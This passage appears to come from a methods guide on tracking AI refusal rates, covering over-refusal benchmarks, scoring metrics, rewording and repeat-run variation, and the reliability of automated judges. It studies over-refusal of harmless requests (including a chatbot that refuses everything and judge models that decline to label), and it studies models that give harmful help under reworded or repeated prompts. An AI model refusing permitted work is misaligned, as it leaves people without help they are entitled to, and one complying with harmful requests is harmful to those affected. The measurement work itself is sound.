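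Another option is to weight categories by how often people make such requests. This gives the closest estimate of the share of actual harmful requests that a service refuses. However, outsiders rarely have the traffic data, and rare but catastrophic requests barely affect the total. If one harmful request in 10,000 concerned biological weapons, a complete failure to refuse them would lower the overall refusal rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

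The right weights depend on what the score is for. The tester should choose them before the first wave and keep them fixed, because a change in weights can look exactly like a change in the model. Publishers of rankings have different priorities. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Decision Index, which ranks models built to make decisions. It dropped a safety test called WildGuardTest because of saturation, cut another test's weight from 25% to 10%, and added new tests. This may well rank current models better, but scores from before and after the revision don't form a single series. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, describes how the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro lost fourth place on the same company's Intelligence Index about a week after the model's debut, when the index changed.

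Sometimes the suite has to change. If only the weights change, the tester can recalculate the scores for every earlier wave from the saved category results. If the requests change, the tester should run the old and new suites on the same day. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the apparent change comes from the suite.

### Harmless counterparts

Goody-2, a chatbot that refuses everything, would rank as the safest if judged by SORRY-Bench scores alone. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend also running an over-refusal test, such as XSTest or OR-Bench.

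XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, all written by hand. Each harmless prompt has some feature that might set off a crude filter, such as a word with two meanings, a figure of speech or a reference to a violent historical event. An example would be asking how to kill a frozen computer program. The harmful prompts are worded similarly, but a model should refuse them. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will therefore do badly on one set or the other.

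XSTest is now of limited use for comparing new models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated. A tracking suite can still include the test to catch serious regressions, such as a service suddenly failing these easy prompts.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) is far larger because a program wrote the prompts. It has 80,000 prompts in ten categories that seem likely to provoke mistaken refusals, about 1,000 of which are hard even for leading models. It also has 600 toxic prompts to expose models that simply answer everything. The hard prompts are useful for tracking because they leave plenty of room for scores to rise or fall, but they are unrepresentative by design. A 20% refusal rate on them would not mean that models refuse one in five harmless requests from ordinary users. Testers who borrow from OR-Bench should also read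 the prompts they pick, because an automatically written "harmless" request may be borderline.

Ideally, a suite's harmless prompts cover the same categories as its harmful ones, as they do in the Safety Index. If a developer tightens a biology filter, the model will refuse more harmless biology questions, and a general collection of harmless prompts may contain too few of them to show the increase.

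With both rates in hand, a tester may want to combine them. A simple measure is Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests:

$$J = (\text{refusal rate on harmful requests}) - (\text{refusal rate on harmless requests})$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything, answers everything, or decides at random scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

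The Safety Index combines the rates differently. It takes a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, and it gives refusals more weight because the harms are so grave. With equal weights, an ordinary mean of those two rates would rank models exactly as J does. With unequal weights the order can change, as in this invented example, where refusals get 80% of the weight:

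| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Youden's J | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95% | 30% | 0.65 | 90.0% |
| Discriminating model | 88% | 5% | 0.83 | 89.4% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80.0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.0% |

The discriminating model is well ahead on J. On the weighted mean, the strict model scores slightly higher, even though it refuses six times as many harmless requests, and a model that nobody could use scores 80%. Trading usefulness for strictness in this way may be right for weapons of mass destruction but would be absurd for legal advice, so a single weight is hard to defend across a broad suite.

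The number of harmless requests matters as much as the number of harmful ones. For the strict model, 440 requests of each kind would give J a margin of error of about five points either way. With 440 harmful requests but only 44 harmless ones, the margin would grow to about 14 points.

No combined score can replace the two refusal rates it is calculated from. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless ones has a J of 0.80, and so does a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. A service could move from the first pair of rates to the second between waves and become twenty times as likely to comply with a harmful request, while its J stayed the same.

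### Positive controls

SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 hand-written prompts on subjects such as child abuse, suicide and scams, is a good source of positive controls, which check the test itself. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a collection of safety tests, includes it as a rough lower bound covering obviously or universally harmful requests.

A formatting error in a test can substantially change its results. When Xie and colleagues left out the formatting markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, compliance by Llama 2 and Gemma models rose by 7 to 30 points, while Llama 3 models were hardly affected. If an update to a test script dropped those markers, a tester might wrongly report that a model's safeguards had weakened.

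The tester should run the controls at the start of each wave and decide in advance how many failures will trigger a check. A model that refuses each of 20 controls 99% of the time will still comply with at least one in about 18% of waves, but with two or more in fewer than 2%. Two failures are therefore a reasonable signal to stop and check the model version, access path, formatting and judge. If those are all in order and the controls fail again, the safeguards may have broken down, and the tester should report it.

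Faults can also push the refusal rate up. SORRY-Bench counts any response without substantive help as a refusal, including an error message or a string of nonsense. During an outage, a service could therefore score 100% on harmful requests and pass every positive control. Including a few requests that no service would decline, such as a question about the capital of France, will catch this. If those are also scored as refusals, the tester should discard the wave and run it again.

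## Experiments with rewording and repetition

Even a suite with balanced categories and working controls usually sends each request once, in one wording. But people phrase the same request in many ways, and a model's response can vary with the wording or between repeats of the same prompt. Researchers have measured both effects by changing only a request's wording or by resending the same prompt.

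### Building a rewording set

If the original request is for a phishing email that appears to come from a bank, a good rewording asks in different words for the same email, aimed at the same people and in the same detail. A version that asks how such emails work is milder, and one that also asks how to use the stolen password is more serious, so neither belongs in the set.

Writing the versions by hand is slow, and chatbots may refuse to rephrase a harmful request or may soften it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, mostly avoided this problem by using machine translation, which has no safety filter. They made English paraphrases by translating each request into another language and back. Testers who use a chatbot need to give it strict instructions. The template in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*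 (2026) requires exactly the same harmful intent and a length within a factor of two of the original. It also forbids softening, excuses and persuasion.

The reworded prompts are then checked. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, automated this step for ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts that look risky. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests and generated five variants of each. A program scored how closely each variant matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match, and rejected any that scored below 0.60. Another check removed near-duplicates, which were variants with more than 90% overlap in characters. A final check kept only prompts with a middling risk score, from 0.30 to 0.70.

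An automatic check with a loose threshold might accept the phishing request's harmless counterpart as a rewording of it. Some of ParaGuard's variants deliberately use softer or harsher keywords, which may change how serious a request seems, and Anonto and colleagues describe no human review. For harmful requests, at least two people should compare every version with the original and reject any that changes the meaning or severity. They should finish before any model is tested on the prompts, because dropping wordings after seeing the results would bias the score.

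Ordinary rewording differs from deliberate disguise, in which someone alters a request to get it past the safeguards. Tests of disguise measure resistance to attack, which can improve while responses to plainly worded requests stay the same. A suite can include both kinds of test but should report their results separately.

### Styles and languages

SORRY-Bench has 20 reworded versions of its 440 requests, or 8,800 extra prompts. Ten of the 20 are closer to disguise. The others are ordinary variations, five in style and five in language. Xie and colleagues tried them on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the results are now mainly of historical interest:

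| Wording | Change in compliance rate, in points (range over eight models) | Models that complied more often |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 to +2 | 2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 | 4 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 | 5 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 | 8 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 | 6 |
| French | −1 to +8 | 7 |
| Simplified Chinese | −3 to +15 | 7 |
| Malayalam | −58 to +55 | 4 |
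| Tamil | −49 to +56 | 5 |
| Marathi | −28 to +60 | 4 |

Technical vocabulary was the only variation that made all eight models comply more often. Changes of one or two points mean little, since each model gave a single response to each of the 440 prompts.

The results for Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi are harder to interpret. Gemma 7B complied with 18% of requests in English and 78% in Marathi, while Mistral 7B complied with 67% in English and 9% in Malayalam. Mistral's lower rate probably doesn't reflect greater caution, because Xie and colleagues found that some models just repeated the translated request, which counts as a refusal. Testers should therefore include harmless requests in each language to check that the model can answer at all. GPT-4o's compliance rate stayed within four points of its English rate in all five languages.

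In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful requests much less often in four West African languages than in English. Faruna gave the model 14 harmful requests per language in January 2026. It refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

With only 14 requests, these rates are rough. The Wilson intervals, calculated from the nearest whole counts, are 69% to 99% for English (13 refusals), 33% to 79% for Yoruba (8) and 16% to 61% for Igala (5). The gap between English and Igala is therefore too large for the small sample to explain, but the ranking of the four African languages could easily be due to chance.

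The comparison also can't separate the effect of language from the effect of framing, because the English prompts were bare requests, whereas the others placed the request in a local cultural setting. In addition, Faruna identified refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot". Faruna acknowledges that a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance, and such errors would exaggerate the gap.

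Faruna summarises the loss with a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, defined as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the other language to the rate in English. For Igala that would be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the published figure is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. Anyone continuing the series should use the refusal rates themselves.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-BENCH 2024, found a much smaller drop for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.12 lower on non-English prompts. Most other models had smaller drops. The languages and prompts differ from Faruna's, so both results may be right. Settling the question for West African languages would require direct translations of the same requests, checked by native speakers, and a judge that can read the responses.

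### Steady averages and unstable requests

Zhou and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how rewording affects refusal rates. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and a less direct phrasing. Paraphrasing changed each model's refusal rate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

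Responses to individual requests varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help with 14.9% of requests in the original wording, and the rate was no higher in any other wording. But it gave harmful help with 27.8% of requests in at least one of the five wordings. For each of the five models, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe response in the original wording but harmful help in another.

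Some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the requests. When Zhou and colleagues counted only rewordings that their judge considered faithful, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly, to 25.9%. They also tested whether chance could explain the result by sending the original wording five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe.

The instability affects harmless requests too. Between 6% and 18% of XSTest's harmless prompts got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one rewording.

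One wording per request may be enough to estimate a model's overall refusal rate, but not to establish that the model refuses a particular request. On average, testing with one wording found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing with three found about 85%. Those shares apply only to these five wordings, three of which relied on the same Chinese translation software. Adding wordings can increase but not reduce the number of requests that fail in at least one, so waves are comparable on that measure only if they use the same number of wordings.

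A refusal rate also doesn't show how consistently a model treats different wordings of the same request. Suppose two models each refuse 10 of 100 harmless prompts, which consist of 20 requests worded five ways each. The first model refuses all five wordings of two requests, so it treats every request consistently. The second refuses one wording of each of ten requests, so it is inconsistent on half of the 20 requests.

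Anonto and colleagues tried to measure such contradictions with ParaGuard. For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They then compared the refused prompt $r$ with each accepted prompt $a$:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,U$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the model's internal representations of the words, $P$ is the difference between the probabilities it assigned to them, and $U$ is the difference in its overall uncertainty about the text. The average over the five neighbours is the refused prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

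Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are far more consistent.

That conclusion goes too far, because the five neighbours need not come from the refused prompt's own rewording set, and the index measures how differently the model processed the texts rather than how often it gave inconsistent responses. The index also uses each model's internal numbers, which may be on different scales. For tracking, it is simpler to count the rewording sets in which a model refuses some versions and answers others. This count needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works for commercial services.

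### Sending the same prompt again

How much a model's responses vary from run to run depends partly on temperature. Before choosing each word, or piece of a word, the model gives every candidate a score $z_i$. The temperature $T$ determines how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1, a response has a 90% chance of opening with a word that leads to a refusal and a 10% chance of opening with one that leads to help. At temperature 0.5, the chances become about 99% and 1%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word.

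Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 responses. An AI judge labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. On average, 7.8% of prompts received more than one label over five runs at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

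A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where in theory its responses should be identical. A server processes several users' prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. If the rounding changes one word, the rest of the response can diverge. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12% to 58% of responses were identical from run to run at temperature 0, but the refusal verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

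Some of Larsen's flips came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. Using three labels also produced more flips. Over all 20 runs, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but the share falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal and 17.8% if it counts as compliance. These choices may help explain why Zhou and colleagues, who used a yes-or-no label and ran their judge at temperature 0, saw no flips.

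Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how often a single run is misleading. One run disagreed with the majority label over all 20 runs, which covered four temperatures, in about 7.5% of cases. Compared with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, one run disagreed in 1.3% of cases at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. To get above 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and five at 0.7 or above, or ten if the tester pools temperatures. But five runs match a five-run majority by definition, so these data can't show that five is enough.

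A 7.5% error in labelling prompts does not necessarily mean a 7.5-point error in the refusal rate. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the overall results. If a model complies with each prompt in 40% of runs, the majority label for every prompt is refusal, and a single run contradicts that label 40% of the time. Yet over many prompts, single runs give the correct compliance rate of 40%, while majority labels give zero. A tester who wants a refusal rate should therefore average repeated runs instead of taking a majority vote.

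Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variation between runs, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. In Miller's hypothetical example, a model's true average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0. Similarly, a model that helps with a harmful request in 10% of runs at the service's normal temperature might refuse it in every test run at temperature 0.

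Repetition is most valuable for finding rare failures. If a model has a 1% chance of helping with a harmful request, the chance that it helps at least once is about 10% in ten runs and 63% in 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. The number of requests with at least one harmful response was 6 to 60 times higher than when each request was sampled once, and the ranking of models sometimes changed.

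Recent models show the same effect. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, in adversarial scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of scenarios in a single run, but over ten runs it failed at least once in 11% of scenarios. The 3% figure is closer to what a user who tries once would encounter, and the 11% figure to what a persistent user would.

### Why 1,000 responses can count as 182

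Because responses to the same request are not independent, each extra rewording or repeat adds less information than a new request would. Statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. It compares the variance of an estimate from grouped data with the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests built from groups of paraphrases:

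$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of responses, $m$ is the number per request, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same request. A correlation of 0 means the responses are independent, and 1 means every response to a request gets the same label. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent responses that would give the same precision.

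If a test suite words each of 100 requests in ten ways, and responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 responses are then equivalent to about 182 independent ones (1,000 / 5.5). At a refusal rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, compared with 1.9 points for 1,000 independent responses.

More rewordings would barely help. With $k$ requests, the formula becomes

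$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}$$

As $m$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but $\rho$ remains because it reflects what all versions of a request have in common. With 100 requests and a correlation of 0.5, no number of rewordings can count as more than 200 independent responses.

The table shows the effective sample size for four ways of collecting 1,000 responses:

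| Design | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, one response each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 requests, two each | 909 | 667 | 526 |
| 200 requests, five each | 714 | 333 | 217 |
| 100 requests, ten each | 526 | 182 | 110 |

Losses of this size occur in real tests. Miller examined a test of 250 maths problems, each written in ten languages. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average, was 1.88 times what it would have been for 2,500 independent questions, so the test was only about as precise as one with 700 independent questions.

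Identical repeats can be even more alike. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of a coding test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention by name, found a correlation of only 0.258, but with 20 runs per prompt, its 2,400 responses carried only as much information as about 407 independent ones. Neither test involved refusals. A tester should estimate the correlation from a pilot, for example by sending 50 requests in five wordings each, and should estimate it separately for rewordings and repeats.

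The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur warns against using it in formulas that require a whole number of independent trials. For a final interval, especially near 0% or 100%, Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, which gives each request its own chance of failure.

Published results often leave out the information needed for these analyses. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed at least once but not the share of responses that were harmful. A report should give both counts, along with the number of requests, wordings and runs.

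### When to add requests, wordings or runs

Extra responses nearly always improve an estimate of the overall refusal rate most when they come from new requests. New requests reduce every source of random variation, while rewordings and repeats don't reduce the variation between requests. The same applies within a category. Ten self-harm requests in five wordings each give 50 responses, but if responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 are only as informative as about 17 independent responses.

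In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot. That plan used all the available questions before adding new wordings. The variation in refusal suites may be divided differently, but the same reasoning applies.

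Rewordings become worthwhile when good new requests run out, or when a tester wants to know whether refusals depend on phrasing. They also guard against the bias of using only one phrasing, which adding more requests can't fix. If a suite phrases everything as a command, even 10,000 requests will measure only how a model responds to commands. Questions might get a different refusal rate, as they did from several models tested in SORRY-Bench.

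Testing even a few wordings can be informative. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more often when a prompt mentioned a legal role, such as a lawyer's. Rewording that mention changed the size of the effect, with one model's refusals rising from 34 to 57, but did not eliminate it. The conclusion that legal context increases refusals is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the size of the increase.

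Extra runs make sense when the temperature is high or unknown, as in most consumer apps, and the tester wants to describe how the model handles individual requests. They are also the only way to measure how often repeating a refused request eventually gets an answer. But even perfect agreement between runs doesn't show how the model would respond to other phrasings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, likewise says that consistency across runs generalises only to the prompt and model tested.

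To track refusals over time, a tester can reasonably start with as many reviewed requests as is practical, each with one wording and one run. A random subset can then have three to five wordings and several runs, to measure how much each source of variation affects the results.

### Frozen or fresh wordings

A tester who runs a suite repeatedly must also decide whether to keep the same wordings. Keeping them makes the cleanest comparison. A prompt that is unusually easy to refuse in March is probably still easy in April, so its peculiarities largely cancel out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. *Who Gets Named* reports the same advantage when comparing models that all receive the same prompts.

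An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an unchanged model refuses 90% of 400 requests, each sent once per wave. Half of the variation in its responses comes from differences between requests, a third from wording and a sixth from chance between runs. The apparent change between two waves would then have these margins of error:

| What stays the same between waves | Margin of error for the change |
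|---|---|
| Requests and wordings | ±1.7 points |
| Requests only | ±2.9 points |
| Neither | ±4.2 points |

This tester could detect a three-point fall in the refusal rate if the requests used the same wording each time, but the fall would be well within the noise if every test used new requests.

The drawback of fixed prompts is that a developer may come to recognise them, or a model may encounter them in training. The model's refusals would then improve on the suite but not on the same requests worded differently. New wordings make this overfitting harder.

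Updated prompts can also create a false trend if they are harder or easier than the old ones. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the updated prompts were harder on average than the originals, and scores dropped most among the more compliant models. Replacing the old prompts between two waves would therefore have made some models seem to worsen more than others.

Testers usually compromise by keeping a fixed set of wordings and adding some new ones. In each wave, the tester sends all 400 requests in their fixed wordings, then resends a random 100 of them in new wordings. Testers use the fixed wordings to measure change over time and the new ones to check whether that change extends beyond the familiar phrasings.

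If refusals rise from 90% to 97% on the core wordings but stay at 90% on the fresh ones, the model may have learned the core wordings. If both rise, the improvement is more likely to be general, at least for these requests. For a fair comparison, the tester should produce every fresh batch with the same written rules and review process, and compare it with the core wordings of the same 100 requests.

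With the variation assumed above, a fresh part of 100 requests would measure the gap between old and new wordings only to within about six points either way, so a seven-point gap would be barely detectable. Using 200 requests would reduce the margin to about four points. The tester should also send each fresh batch again in the following wave, alongside its replacement. If the old batch gets the same refusal rate as before but the new one gets a lower rate, the difference probably comes from harder wordings rather than a change in the model.

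## How responses are scored

A refusal rate depends partly on who or what labels the responses. Faruna's search for English phrases and Larsen's different ways of counting partial compliance are two examples. Testers can label responses by searching for set phrases, asking a general AI model, using a small model trained for the task, or having people read them.

### Phrases, models and people

Phrase matching is the simplest method. A script searches for wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and labels any response with it as a refusal. AI Watchman, a project that monitors live services, uses such phrase lists. The script costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same text the same label. But it doesn't distinguish an apology that introduces a refusal from one that introduces a complete answer, and it misses refusals in words that aren't on the list.

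A general AI model can take the whole response into account. The tester gives it the request, the response and a written definition, then asks for a label. Changing the definition only takes a new prompt. But the company behind the model may update it between waves, and the model may refuse to label harmful text.

A small model can be trained to score responses, using examples that people have already labelled. The tester can run it on an ordinary server and keep using the same version for years. However, the model also reproduces the labellers' habits, and it may be inaccurate on responses unlike its training examples.

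Researchers check the other three methods against human raters, who can apply a subtle definition and notice when it doesn't fit. But at a minute per response, one rater would need about three working weeks to label 7,000 responses.

### SORRY-Bench's test of judges

Xie and colleagues compared the automatic methods with human labels when they built SORRY-Bench. Six team members labelled 7,040 responses as refusal or compliance, half to the suite's original requests and half to reworded versions. The reworded half was harder to label, partly because some responses contained a bullet list that looked like help but didn't deal with the request. About 70% of the responses were refusals. The team used 2,640 labels to train judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

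They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. A judge that called every response a refusal would agree with the people about 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0. If the judge uses the two labels as often as the people did, a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to about 92% agreement.

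| Judge | Kappa | Time for one pass over the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.37 | about 0 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step first | 0.75 | 1,200 seconds |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 100 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 12 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 18 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the human labels | 0.81 | 11 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the human labels | 0.84 | 112 seconds |
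| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.61 | 13 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.39 | 13 seconds |

After training, a small Mistral model matched GPT-4o at judging responses in about a twentieth of the time. The slowest GPT-4o method took about 20 minutes and cost about $3 per pass, and the benchmark needed hundreds of passes. Xie and colleagues therefore chose the Mistral model as their judge.

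Asking a judge to reason before labeling usually made its labels worse. Llama 3 8B's kappa fell from 0.39 to −0.51 because the model often reacted to the harmful request and declined to give a label, which the team counted as a disagreement.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The trained judges also had the advantage of learning from the same six people's labels, on responses to the same requests. Other teams had trained the ready-made classifiers for their own purposes, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The comparison is good evidence for training a judge on a suite's own definition, but weaker evidence that small trained judges are better in general.

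### Newer audits

Two audits from 2026 tested judges on harmful compliance, and both found serious problems.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark that comes with its own trained classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority view as correct. Gao then tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general models. Precision is the share of responses flagged as harmful that really are harmful, according to the people. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Together they determine what harmful compliance rate each judge would have reported:

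| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

If a tester replaced the HarmBench classifier with Qwen 2.5 7B between two waves of testing, the measured rate of harmful compliance would fall from 53% to 8% even if the responses stayed the same.

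Gao suggests multiplying a reported harmful compliance rate by the judge's precision. This works fairly well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its reported rate from 53% to 44%. It doesn't help when a judge misses most of the harm, as Qwen 2.5 7B does, and that judge's rate stays at about 8%. Gao also recommends that researchers publish their judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of their own data.

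Gao's audit tested only small general models, did not tune their instructions, and left leading commercial models for later work, so it doesn't show that general models always make bad judges. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because the audit used responses that its developers had compiled to validate it. Gao's figures give the classifier a kappa of about 0.80, compared with 0.53 in SORRY-Bench's comparison. A judge's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on another suite.

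Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' responses to plain and adversarial harmful requests. People rated each response on a five-level scale: refusal with an explanation, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. They counted partial compliance and everything above it as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked.

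The researchers then tested four safety judges on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges' accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

However, the sample was unusually difficult. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues first ran another automatic judge over all the responses and kept only those it flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label. Suppose 90% of the responses in an ordinary suite are plain refusals, which a judge labels correctly 99% of the time, and the other 10% are difficult cases, which it labels correctly 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be about 95%, so both the high accuracy in earlier studies and the near-random results in this one could be correct. The difficult cases matter most for tracking, because those are the cases in which a change in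 a model's style can alter its score.

Using several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the four judges were between 51% and 59% accurate overall, but only between 17% and 30% accurate on responses that all the others had mislabelled. If their mistakes were independent, their accuracy on those responses would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. A panel of three judges, such as the one in RefusalBench, can still remove one judge's random errors, but unanimous agreement doesn't prove that a label is right.

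### Two judges and 7.1 million responses

Al Hasan and Biswas ran a much larger comparison, auditing 21 open models on OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (a collection of hate speech) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts based on Wikipedia). The models produced over 7.1 million responses. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

The Llama and Qwen judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 and a kappa of 0.847. On ToxiGen, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate was 8.61% according to one judge and 8.71% according to the other. But the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. Most disagreements involved responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety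 warning.

When harmful responses are rare, a small difference in strictness can produce such a gap. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that finds it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others will be right about 99% of the responses. It will still report a harmful response rate of about 1.1%, which is about 11 times the true rate.

To compare the two judges' reliability, one of the researchers read 50 XSTest responses on which they had disagreed. The researcher's labels matched the Llama judge's in 47 cases and the Qwen judge's in 41. These matches total 88, but there should be at most 50, because a person can agree with only one of two conflicting labels. This is possible only if some matches ignored the difference between refusal and safe compliance, so the figures are weak evidence for preferring the Llama judge.

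Across the 21 models in the audit, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.032. Refusing more doesn't guarantee safer answers. Airavata 7B refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 12% of its toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B was below 1% on both measures. A moderate link remains possible, because with only 21 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Errors in scoring harmful compliance could also have hidden a real relationship.

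### Responses that neither refuse nor help

A response without an explicit refusal may still give no harmful help. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) measured explicit refusals and harmful answers separately. In one part of the study, they sent 50 harmful chemistry requests directly to four OpenAI models, three times each. They used a list of phrases to identify explicit refusals and a panel of three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, to identify harmful answers.

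| Model | Explicit refusals | Harmful answers | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 2.7% | 51.3% |

Explicit refusals almost halved from GPT-5.6-Luna to GPT-6-Luna, but the judges also found fewer harmful answers, with the rate falling from 6.0% to 2.7%. With so few requests, that difference could be due to chance. Counting every response other than an explicit refusal as harmful would wrongly suggest that GPT-6-Luna complied with more than half of the requests.

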